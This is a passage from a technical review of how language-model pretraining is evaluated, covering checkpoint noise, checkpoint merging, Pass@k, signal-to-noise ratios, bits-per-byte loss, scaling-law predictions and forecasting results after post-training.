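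Averaging helped modestly. In one setting, it raised the overall score from 47.7 to 48.3 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4. In another comparison, the standard deviation for exams fell from 2.1 to 1.6. Scores on individual tasks therefore still varied a lot, though some of that variation may have been real progress over that part of the run.

Nishida and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for averaging. If the checkpoints are close together, the score of the averaged model is approximately the average of their scores. When the window of n checkpoints moves forward by one, the newest enters and the oldest leaves, so the smoothed score changes by

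(newest score − oldest score) / n

A moving average over 20 checkpoints would turn a sudden, permanent drop of 10 points into a slide of half a point per checkpoint. The curve is smoother partly because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 checkpoints, so its smoothness doesn't show that each point is more accurate.

### Merging checkpoints and Pass@k

*MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) treats unstable weights and unstable evaluation as separate problems. If a checkpoint happens to be a poor one, even a perfect test would give an unrepresentative result. Relying on one answer per problem can also produce a misleading score, even when the checkpoint is representative.

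For the weights, they use checkpoint averaging, which they call merging. If each checkpoint's weights are a steady value plus random noise with variance Σ, merging N checkpoints leaves a variance of

Σ/N · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the noise in different checkpoints. With no correlation, merging five checkpoints cuts the variance to a fifth and the standard deviation by more than half. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls by only 23%. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkpoints, 12.5 billion tokens apart in one experiment, are far enough apart for the correlation to be negligible. Checkpoints closer together would probably benefit less.

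For the evaluation, they use Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate it, the evaluator samples n answers, counts the number S that are correct, and calculates the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

estimate = 1 − C(n − S, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, Pass@1 is 12.5% and Pass@4 is 45%. Pass@16 is 100% because a selection of all 16 answers must include a correct one.

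The researchers measured stability with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, between a checkpoint's place in the run and its score. τ is the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. A value of 1 means the score never fell, and 0 means a later checkpoint was as likely to score lower as higher. The table gives the average τ over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

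| Model | Ordinary scores | Merging 5 checkpoints | Pass@16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

(The paper prints 0.562 as the Pass@16 average for the smallest model, but the four values in that row average 0.71.)

In a test on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13. The largest gain was on RACE, a reading test, where τ rose from 0.24 to 0.75. The exception was MMLU, where it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The combined method also lowered τ in some cases, such as from 0.66 to 0.62 on the MATH benchmark in the 4-billion-weight model. Individual values are quite uncertain. For HumanEval in the smallest model, τ rose from 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.57) to 0.49 (0 to 0.89).

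A higher τ doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate picture of training, because any method that makes the scores rise steadily will increase τ, even if it hides a real decline. Wang and colleagues got better evidence from 12 small models that differed in the last tenth of pretraining. They fine-tuned all the models in the same way and checked whether their scores stayed in the same order. With a single answer per problem, half of the 66 pairs changed order, which is no better than chance. With Pass@16, only 15 pairs did.

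Pass@k changes the standard of success as well as reducing noise. The researchers calculated Pass@1 and Pass@16 from the same 16 answers, yet τ for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.50 with Pass@1 and 0.72 with Pass@16. Taking the model's most probable answer gave 0.55. The improvement therefore came from the easier standard, not just from the extra answers.

Pass@16 can also conceal a decline, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Suppose the model's chance of solving each problem on each attempt falls from 50% to 30%. Pass@1 drops by 20 points, but Pass@16 drops only from almost 100% to 99.7%.

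Pass@k is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random four times on a four-option question will be right at least once 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese test of academic knowledge, τ fell from 0.91 with ordinary scoring to 0.30 with Pass@4. Wang and colleagues therefore use Pass@k only for tasks where the model writes its own answer.

The merged model often scored higher than the average of its checkpoints, and sometimes higher than the best of them, so merging does more than smooth the old scores. Wang and colleagues compare the merged model to the one that lowering the learning rate at that point would produce. It is therefore a good guide to what the run could produce, but it can do well even if the latest checkpoint has become worse.

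### Repeating the run

None of these methods shows whether a second run would have the same decline. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. They varied only the random starting weights and tested each model at 21 checkpoints.

The table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the standard error from the choice of questions, calculated from the published confidence intervals. The last column gives Kendall's τ for the scores over training.

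| Benchmark | Questions | Variation between seeds | Standard error from questions | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, ranking full answers | 14,042 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

The variation between seeds is usually smaller than the standard error from sampling the questions, because all ten models answered the same questions, so an easy or hard selection affected them all. Still, two runs that differ only in seed would typically score about 3 points apart on COPA and 1 point apart on ARC-Challenge.

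MMLU scores depended heavily on the answer format. When the models had to choose a letter, they still scored close to chance after 210 billion tokens, and their scores fluctuated with almost no upward trend. The same models improved steadily on the same questions when the evaluator ranked the full answers instead. A drop in the letter-choice score at this stage would therefore have been little evidence that the models were getting worse.

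The text a model sees late in training also affects its scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights, using three separate samples of text. Accuracy on CSQA, a test of common sense, was 64.8%, 63.1% and 63.4%. The average over ten benchmarks varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who saw a 1.7-point gap on one benchmark could easily mistake it for the effect of a change in the data.

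Two runs can also score similarly while often choosing different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Both the starting weights and the data order varied. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds, but Cohen's κ for agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two runs with that κ choose the same option about 63% of the time.

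Repeated runs can also confirm that a decline is real. Accuracy dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest of the five model sizes, most clearly in the smallest models. The drop appeared in the median of ten runs, so an unlucky seed can't explain it. Van der Wal and colleagues link it to saturation, a known problem in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for its output layer. The runs show that the models got worse at these tasks, but not that validation loss was still improving at the time.

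Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, were outliers in final accuracy. They were the only runs at that size with sudden spikes in training loss, so in those cases the loss curve showed signs of trouble.

### Grammar scores that change sign

Even a very large benchmark can give an unreliable result at a single checkpoint. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model. It compared models with and without the warm-up at three sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion weights, and on four text mixtures, making 12 comparisons.

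One of their tests was BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They measured the effect of the warm-up at the final checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, and as an average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards. In six of the 12 comparisons, one estimate showed a benefit and the other showed harm. Starting the average anywhere between steps 2,000 and 7,000 gave five or six such reversals. The average score on ten ordinary benchmarks had no reversals for any of these starting points, but had two when the average over checkpoints left out the final one.

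For the smallest model on one mixture, the warm-up seemed to raise the BLiMP score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint. But on average it lowered the score by 0.3 points, and the score was higher with the warm-up at only two of the six checkpoints.

Noise can explain the reversals, so they don't show that the warm-up helped and then harmed the models. In nine of the 12 comparisons, the average effect was less than 1 point in either direction, while the standard deviation between checkpoints was between 1 and 2 points. When the true effect is close to zero, its measured sign is nearly random, and about six reversals in 12 would be expected by chance, which matches the six observed. Repeating one comparison with three seeds gave effects of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points.

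BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so if they were independent, the standard error of a score near 80% would be only about 0.15 points. But the pairs come from a small number of templates, and a change in how the model handles one construction can affect thousands of them. Adding more pairs of the same kinds therefore wouldn't reduce the noise much. Most of the variation was in two groups of pairs, which test quantifiers and words such as "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. In these groups, the standard deviation of the warm-up's effect between checkpoints averaged 5.7 points, compared with 0.9 in the groups that test syntax.

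One BLiMP drop in the study is too large to be this kind of noise. In a longer run with 3 billion weights, the model with the warm-up fell from 79.5% after 84 billion tokens to 64.4% after 100 billion, while its average on the ten ordinary benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 59.1%. Another long run fell from 79.2% to 72.2%, then recovered to 80.7% by the next reported checkpoint. The larger drop came at the end of its run, so it could have been temporary or lasting.

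### Why some studies find ordinary scores steady

These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found that scores on ordinary datasets were stable while scores on their own tests collapsed and recovered. Scale explains part of the conflict. A standard deviation of 2 or 3 points makes it hard to pick the best of several checkpoints, but scores that vary this little look almost flat next to a fall of 81 points.

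The scoring methods also differ. Wen and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring and averaged the results over four selections of solved examples. If the effects of the selections are independent, averaging halves the variation they cause. Nishida and colleagues had the model write its answers, and the MaP experiments used mathematics and coding problems in which one mistake can spoil a long solution. Small changes in the weights can affect scores more when the model writes its answers. But likelihood scoring doesn't guarantee steady results, as BLiMP and the letter version of MMLU show.

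Model size is a weaker explanation. The larger Olmo 3 model in the mode-hopping study has 32 billion weights, while the largest model Nishida and colleagues tested has 13 billion. But their models didn't become consistently steadier with size, and the 81-point collapse occurred in the larger Olmo 3 model.

The type of task probably matters most. Changes on different questions tend to cancel out in a varied benchmark but add up in the mode-hopping tests. BLiMP is between the two in variety, with many different constructions but thousands of similar pairs for some of them, and its fluctuations are also intermediate in size.

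This would also explain why merging five checkpoints reduced the mode-hopping swings without removing them. Merging works best when the checkpoints' errors are independent and vary around a steady level. If one of the five checkpoints has switched strategy and its score has fallen by 81 points, the approximation used by Nishida and colleagues predicts that the merged model's score would still fall by 16 points. The drop would be larger if several neighbouring checkpoints had switched. But a fluctuation that remains after merging isn't necessarily a real change in ability, because correlated noise also remains.

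### A test for calling a decline real

A developer who sees a score fall can check it in the following order, starting with the cheapest steps:

1. Make sure that the earlier score was clearly better than guessing. On 1,000 four-option questions, anything below about 28% could be luck.
2. Compare the two checkpoints question by question, treating related questions as a group. For a planned comparison of two checkpoints, a drop of two standard errors is reasonable evidence. For the worst drop among 40 checkpoints, the threshold should be about three. If 100 independent answers changed, that means at least 65 going from right to wrong.
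3. Score both checkpoints again with different solved examples in the prompt, and with several sampled answers if the model writes its own. If the fall appears under only one format or scoring rule, the ability itself may be unchanged.
4. Try new questions that test the same skill, to rule out a peculiarity of the original set.
5. To find out whether the decline lasts, compare the average score of several checkpoints before the fall with that of several later ones, leaving out the checkpoint that raised the alarm. The two groups shouldn't overlap. In the example with 1,000 questions, comparing five checkpoints with five others would reduce the standard error from 1.0 to about 0.45 points, if their errors were independent.
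6. To find out whether the training method is responsible, repeat the run with another seed, or at least repeat the stretch around the fall with different text.

A brief collapse can pass the first four steps and fail the fifth, but it is still a real change in that checkpoint. It matters to anyone who plans to use or fine-tune the checkpoint.

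## Which measurements track progress and predict the finished model

Developers need a measurement that moves steadily enough for them to interpret its changes, and that predicts the result they want, which is usually the performance of a larger model or of the same model after further training. A measurement with almost no noise can still be useless for choosing a model. For example, the number of completed training steps never falls during a run, but it can't show which of two datasets will produce a better model.

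| Measurement | Movement during a run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss on general text | Very steady | Changes in any particular skill |
| Loss on the correct answers | Usually steady | Wrong options, and whether the model can write the answer itself |
| Right option's share of the probability | Less steady | Answers that aren't on the list |
| Accuracy | Often noisy | Progress that hasn't yet changed an answer |
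| Score after fine-tuning | Varies with the task and the fine-tuning | How the model responds to later training |

### Signal and noise

Suppose a developer has to choose between two datasets and can train only one large model. Developers usually train a small model on each dataset, test both on a benchmark, and use the better model's dataset for the large one. Heineman and colleagues measure how often this works using a benchmark's decision accuracy, which is the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Guessing would give 50%. They also study how well a scaling law fitted to small models' results predicts a large model's score. They measure the relative error of the prediction, so predicting 38% when the true score is 40% is an error of 5%.

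They expected a benchmark to rank datasets well if its scores differ a lot between models but little between neighbouring checkpoints of one model:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / their mean

The signal is the spread of scores across models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise is the variation in score between the last checkpoints of a single run, each divided by the mean score. If 25 models score between 30% and 42%, with a mean of 36%, and each model's score varies by about 1 point between its last checkpoints, the signal is 12/36, or 0.33, the noise is 1/36, or 0.028, and the ratio is 12. If the scores varied by 4 points instead, the ratio would be 3, and many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

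Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so the variation between those checkpoints is a good substitute for repeating the run to measure a benchmark's noise.

The main experiments covered 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. To measure decision accuracy, the researchers trained models with 60 to 750 million weights on 25 different datasets and used them to predict how the datasets would rank at about a billion weights. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. To test scaling laws, the researchers predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B from those of much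 smaller models. The noise in the large model's last 30 checkpoints explained 43% of the variation in prediction error. Some connection between noise and error is unavoidable, because even a perfect scaling law can't predict whether the final checkpoint will happen to score high or low.

The 63% figure may be slightly optimistic because the researchers compared about 20 other measures of spread and kept the one that worked best, although many of the others gave similar results. Their measure also depends only on the best and worst models, so one terrible dataset can raise a benchmark's signal without making the other 24 easier to tell apart.

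### Loss on the correct answers

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of improving benchmarks, and changing the metric helped most. They replaced the usual scores with the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

P is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes corrects for the answer's length. An English letter is one byte, so "iron" is four bytes. If a model gives "iron" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 5.64 bits, or 1.41 bits per byte.

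The table shows how the change affects the signal-to-noise ratio of models with a billion weights, and decision accuracy when models with 150 million weights predict the ranking at a billion weights.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
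| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score on all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The improvement is largest in mathematics and code. Models this small solve so few mathematics problems that their scores rank datasets about as well as chance, but their loss on the solutions already differs between datasets. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced the prediction error of scaling laws on 73%, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

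Decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and large models, so the 95.7% for HumanEval means that small models' loss on the reference programs predicts larger models' loss on those programs well. It doesn't show that the dataset with the lower loss produces a model that writes more working programs. Bits per byte is steadier than accuracy, but whether it predicts success depends on the task.

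On multiple-choice questions, the relationship can fail because the loss ignores the wrong options. In the earlier example about Earth's core, "iron" rose from 0.02 to 0.04 and "magma" from 0.01 to 0.05, while the other two options stayed at 0.01. Bits per byte on "iron" improves from 1.41 to 1.16, although the model now picks "magma". The right option's share of the probability is

share = P(right option) / total P of the listed options

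The right option's share of the probability falls from 40% to 36%, so tracking it would have revealed the problem. A developer can calculate this share and bits per byte from the same probabilities. If bits per byte improves while the share falls, the wrong options are gaining probability proportionally faster than the right one. However, the share is harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the predictability disappears once the calculation includes the wrong options.

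When a benchmark requires the model to write its own answer, the loss measures only how well the model predicts one reference solution, given the correct beginning of that solution. A model that would solve the problem another way can therefore have a high loss. A model can also have a low loss because it predicts the later steps of a proof well, even though it may be unable to find the first step itself.

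### Dropping questions and averaging scores

The second remedy was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the top 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. On a synthetic benchmark made with AutoBencher, using six subtasks instead of the full set raised it by 5 points.

They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark measures, and a developer who tests 16 subjects won't notice if the model gets worse at one of the other 41.

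The third remedy was to average the scores of a run's last few checkpoints. Unlike merging, this doesn't change the weights. With bits per byte as the metric, averaging the scores of both small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell slightly, probably because the bits-per-byte scores already had little checkpoint noise. Averaging the small models' scores also reduced the prediction error on 20 of 30 benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it fell from 7.5% to 3.9%.

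Smoothing also helps in deciding which of several runs to stop early. When Heineman and colleagues compared unfinished models, a moving average of past scores predicted the final ranking better than the latest score at almost every point in training. However, smoothing can hide a brief collapse.

### When losses are comparable

Loss is most informative when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a paper on what small training runs can reveal about large ones, describes work by Mayilvahanan and co-workers. They found that when the pretraining data is fixed, pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability across changes in model size, architecture, training settings and even the tokenizer. This explains why loss works so well as a guide to designing models.

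A slightly lower validation loss doesn't necessarily mean better benchmark scores. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares three training recipes that differ in learning rate and batch size. Their final validation losses were 2.4878, 2.4933 and 2.4958. On every benchmark, one of the two recipes with higher loss did best, and the winner varied by task. The largest gap in loss, 0.008 nats, corresponds to a difference of less than 1% in the typical probability of the right token. Differences in particular skills or noise in the benchmarks can easily outweigh that. Runs in the wider comparison also changed places in the loss ranking when the learning rate fell at the end of training, so earlier loss didn't always reliably predict even the final loss.

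A change of tokenizer is easy to correct for by converting the loss to bits per byte, which is the loss per token in nats divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. For example, a model with a loss of 2.4 nats per token and an average of 4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.87 bits per byte. A model with 2.8 nats per token and 5 bytes per token has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, at 0.81 bits. The comparison is fair only if both models predict the same text.

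No such conversion exists for a change in training data. Testing each model on held-out text from its own dataset favors the one with more predictable text, while testing both on the same text favors the one whose training data is more similar to that text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. They chose a public dataset and a published model recipe to represent each year, starting with GPT-2 and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and trained models using different combinations of dataset and recipe. Because the datasets differed, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. These scores were noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different seeds to try to reduce the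 noise.

At the largest budget tested, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han note that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well. Part of the measured gain from better data could also reflect preparation for this kind of test, because some recent datasets come from filters trained to select text that improves model performance, and developers may have judged that improvement on similar benchmarks.

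Lourie and colleagues show that the relationship between validation loss and benchmark scores can depend heavily on the validation text. Using published results, they plotted HellaSwag scores against validation loss for models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Both groups of models followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. But the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss when the loss was measured on text in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, which lowers the loss on programming languages without helping much with HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reversed which collection appeared better, although the models and their scores were the same.

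### The dispute over predicting benchmark scores

Researchers disagree about whether benchmark scores follow predictable laws as models grow. Lourie and colleagues classified 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and co-workers according to how scores changed with loss. Only 18 followed a smooth curve of the form

score = a · e^(c · x) + b

where x is the validation loss and a, b and c are constants. These make up the 39% mentioned earlier. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

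They also compared ten tasks that appeared in both this study and another. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one and improved smoothly in the other, even though both studies trained models on some of the same data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but those models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers design their experiments.

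Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skip loss and predict accuracy directly from the training budget C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect model gives 1, and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. For example, an accuracy of 62.5% on four-option questions gives Q = 0.5. If α is 0.2, ten times the budget raises Q to 0.65, which is an accuracy of 73%. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, so it can describe a benchmark on which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

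The researchers tested the formula on 12 benchmarks in a study with 130 training experiments. They fitted its constants to models trained with less computing power, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with extra constants had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

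The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their main law to results from 12 popular benchmarks, using one basic model design and a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights. They left out scores less than 5 points above guessing because these were especially noisy. Lourie and colleagues examined a much wider set of tasks and tested whether trends held when the data and test format changed. They classified sudden improvements as irregular, although an S-shaped law might fit them. A developer who holds the setup constant and avoids scores near chance can often predict the next model's accuracy, but the same law may not work for a new task or a different setup.

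Neither result gives much evidence about falls in score within a single run. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only the final checkpoint of each run, and the score their formula predicts can only rise with the budget. An extended version with separate terms for model size and data has the same property. If a score collapsed and recovered halfway through one of the runs, the fit wouldn't change.

### K2-Horizon: overruling the measured scores

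The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had to decide whether to trust measured scores or predictions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes three candidate mixtures of pretraining data, all containing web text, code, mathematics and SFT-style data (instructions and conversations like those developers normally use for supervised fine-tuning). The last two columns give the average score on 13 benchmarks.

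| Mixture | Web text | Mathematical reasoning | SFT-style data | Measured, 1.5 billion weights | Predicted, 31.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | Between the others | 56.7 |
| SFT-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

In the largest trial runs, the SFT-heavy mixture was best and the web-heavy mixture was worst. The SFT-heavy model led at every checkpoint the team evaluated, so checkpoint noise doesn't explain its lead. But the developers suspected that it wouldn't last. Instructions and worked solutions help a model quickly, but their benefit levels off, whereas a larger model can keep learning from varied web text. They therefore predicted the scores at full scale in two stages:

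1. For each mixture, they trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion weights and measured their loss, in bits per byte, on validation sets covering different kinds of text. They fitted a scaling law to each set and extrapolated the losses to models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens.
2. Using checkpoints from earlier experiments with up to 7 billion weights, they fitted a linear formula for each benchmark that converts losses into a score. They then applied it to the extrapolated losses.

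The inputs to the second stage were the losses on ten validation sets and the "answer loss", which is the model's loss on answers it has generated itself rather than on the correct answers. Answer loss measures the model's confidence, so it can be low even when the answers are wrong.

The predictions reversed the measured ranking at all three sizes. At 31.2 billion weights, the web-heavy mixture came out best on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, and the math-heavy mixture was best on the other two, which both test mathematics. The developers followed the prediction and adopted the web-heavy mixture, but for most of the models they moved about 4 percentage points of the web share to mathematics and other languages.

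The prediction relies on a long extrapolation. The target was about 20 times the size of the largest trial model and used about 340 times as many tokens as the longest trial in the first stage. Small errors in the fitted curves could easily reverse the 0.7-point gap between the web-heavy and math-heavy mixtures, and perhaps also the 2.3-point gap between the web-heavy and SFT-heavy ones. The team describes no full-scale run on either rejected mixture, so the reversal itself remains untested. The finished models' strong results show that the web-heavy mixture worked, but not that it was the best of the three.

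Limited data is another reason to doubt the SFT-heavy mixture. A 20-trillion-token run would use about 2.6 trillion tokens of SFT-style data. The sources that the developers list for this category total roughly 750 billion, so the model would see them about three and a half times. A 59-billion-token trial run would need less than 8 billion and wouldn't repeat any. The small runs therefore probably understate the mixture's disadvantages at full scale.

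Krajewski and colleagues argue against two-stage predictions because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. But their direct method needs benchmark scores clearly above guessing, which would be hard to get from such small models on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition among the 13 benchmarks. Predicting the scores of the 1.5-billion-weight models would be a good test of the K2-Horizon procedure. If it failed to reproduce the SFT-heavy lead at that size, its predictions for larger models would be less convincing.

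### Predicting the model after further training

Developers usually put a base model through post-training before release. This includes fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. A measurement that ranks base models correctly may not predict how they rank after post-training.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of open models with up to a trillion weights. The developers keep a benchmark for monitoring pretraining only if its scores are stable during the run and agree with results after post-training. They measure this agreement by using Kendall's τ to compare the ranking on the benchmark with the ranking after post-training.

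The developers try to repair benchmarks that fail either test. Base models often lose points because they don't follow instructions well, so the developers add simple instructions and examples to the prompt or turn the question into a fill-in-the-blank. They also use Pass@k to reduce noise. The agreement test usefully excludes benchmarks that rise smoothly but don't predict how the finished model will perform. The stability test, like the choice of benchmarks for LilMoo, could exclude some real warnings.

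Bits per byte can sometimes predict results after fine-tuning, at least when the differences are large. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports fine-tuning three base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens and testing them on SWE-bench Verified, where they scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. Before fine-tuning, their losses on decisive actions in recorded coding sessions were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, so ranking them by loss gave the same order. Two other tests of the base models also gave this order. But a random ranking of three models is right one time in six, and these were separate models with very different abilities, which are much easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

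Fine-tuning each candidate checkpoint before testing it is more direct, but the result still depends on the test. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports fine-tuning checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, the same set of conversations that Springer and colleagues used. With longer pretraining, the loss after fine-tuning kept falling on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations, but it levelled off or rose slightly on another set of conversations. In direct comparisons of answers, models fine-tuned from later checkpoints did about as well as the one fine-tuned from the final checkpoint.

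Models that score similarly after fine-tuning can still differ in ways that matter later in training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different final selection of 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already seen. They then gave all six the same fine-tuning. The models scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. But they ended up very different after the same next stage of training, both with reinforcement learning and with a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. The experiment changed the data on purpose, so it doesn't show how much ordinary neighbouring checkpoints would diverge.

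One response is to measure how fast a model learns as well as how well it does at the start. *No Second Run* (2026) calls this learning aptitude. For most of the models in the study, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data, so each doubling of the data added a similar number of points. Suppose one model scores 44 after a little fine-tuning and gains 2 points per doubling, while another scores 40 and gains 4. They draw level after two doublings, and after four the second leads 56 to 52, so choosing by a single early test would have meant picking the wrong model. The paper leaves the use of this measure for choosing checkpoints within one run to future work.

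The starting score can also depend on the test procedure. In the same study, different procedures for running HumanEval gave different scores for the same checkpoint, and their relative results changed during pretraining. The researchers therefore tried every available procedure and kept the highest score. This avoids penalizing a model for an unfamiliar format, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

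Another approach is to test what happens when the weights change. Watts and colleagues found that models whose loss was less sensitive to such changes did better after post-training, even when their base loss was no lower. *Neural Thickets* (2026) introduces a measure called solution density, which counts improvements instead of damage:

δ(m) = probability that a random change to the weights raises the task score by at least m

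To estimate the density of good solutions near a model's existing weights, a researcher makes many slightly altered copies of the model and tests each one. If 30 of 1,000 copies score at least 2 points higher than the original, the density for a 2-point margin is 3%. In Qwen2.5 models, this density rose with model size.

A high density could identify a checkpoint that will improve easily with further training, but the Qwen comparison used finished, instruction-tuned models of different sizes, so it provides no evidence about checkpoints of one base model. The measure also depends on the starting score. A checkpoint saved during a temporary collapse might have a very high density because many small changes could restore the lost answers, while a better checkpoint would have less room to improve. Researchers could test whether density predicts improvement by measuring it at the three Olmo 3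 checkpoints around the arithmetic collapse, then fine-tuning all three in the same way.

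## Pretraining loss as a yardstick for frontier models

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to judge how fast their models are advancing and when to hold back. He compares finished models rather than checkpoints from a single run, so his figures can't show a score falling while loss improves, but they do raise the wider question of how far to rely on a single number.

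### OpenAI's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to slow AI development together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call left open how to measure the pace.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that can predict which tokens are likely can give them shorter codes. With an ideal code, a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Pachocki therefore regards progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI.

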